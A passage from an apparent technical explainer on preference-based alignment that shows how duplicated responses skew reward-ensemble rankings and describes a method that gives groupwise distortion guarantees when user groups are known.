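| b, c, a | 36% | 27.5% |
| c, a, b | 19% | 27.5% |

If developers pick a model at random and use its top-ranked response, c appears 19 per cent of the time with the first ensemble and 27.5 per cent with the second. In fact, 30 per cent of annotators like c best.

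Duplicates matter only when the ensemble is imperfectly calibrated, as a small one usually is, because perfect calibration requires every pair to match however often it occurs. The error is averaged over pairs sampled from the original language model, so an answer that the model writes in many ways counts more. Suppose that a and b each make up 10 per cent of the samples, so that 2 per cent of pairs compare them. An ensemble with an average squared error of 0.005 can then be wrong about that comparison by up to 50 percentage points. If extra versions of c cut a and b to 5 per cent each, an ensemble with the same average error can get the comparison completely wrong.

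With a single reward function, ordering a pair against the majority instead of with it adds p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1 to the squared error, where p is the majority's share. This increase equals the majority's margin, so the best single function reproduces the Kemeny ranking. In the a, b, c example, that ranking changes when someone adds two copies of c. Distinctness weights on the sampled pairs would reduce the copies' effect, but no known experiment has tried them.

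### When developers know the groups

Custom instructions and account settings sometimes reveal which groups a user belongs to. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this information to train one policy that can answer different users differently. Within each group, hardly any fixed mixture of responses beats the policy by a noticeable margin, even when the groups overlap. With enough data, every group gets the welfare guarantee D that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole. If the members of a group share a favourite response, and the KL limit allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

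In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the method's distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

Copies increase the number of comparisons needed to reach the guarantee but do not weaken it. That number grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it grows in proportion to m(m − 1)/2 if developers choose pairs at random from m responses. Adding one copy of each of ten responses therefore multiplies it by about 4.2. If developers instead compare a response from the current policy with another chosen at random, the number grows in proportion to m − 1, and the same copies multiply it by about 2.1.
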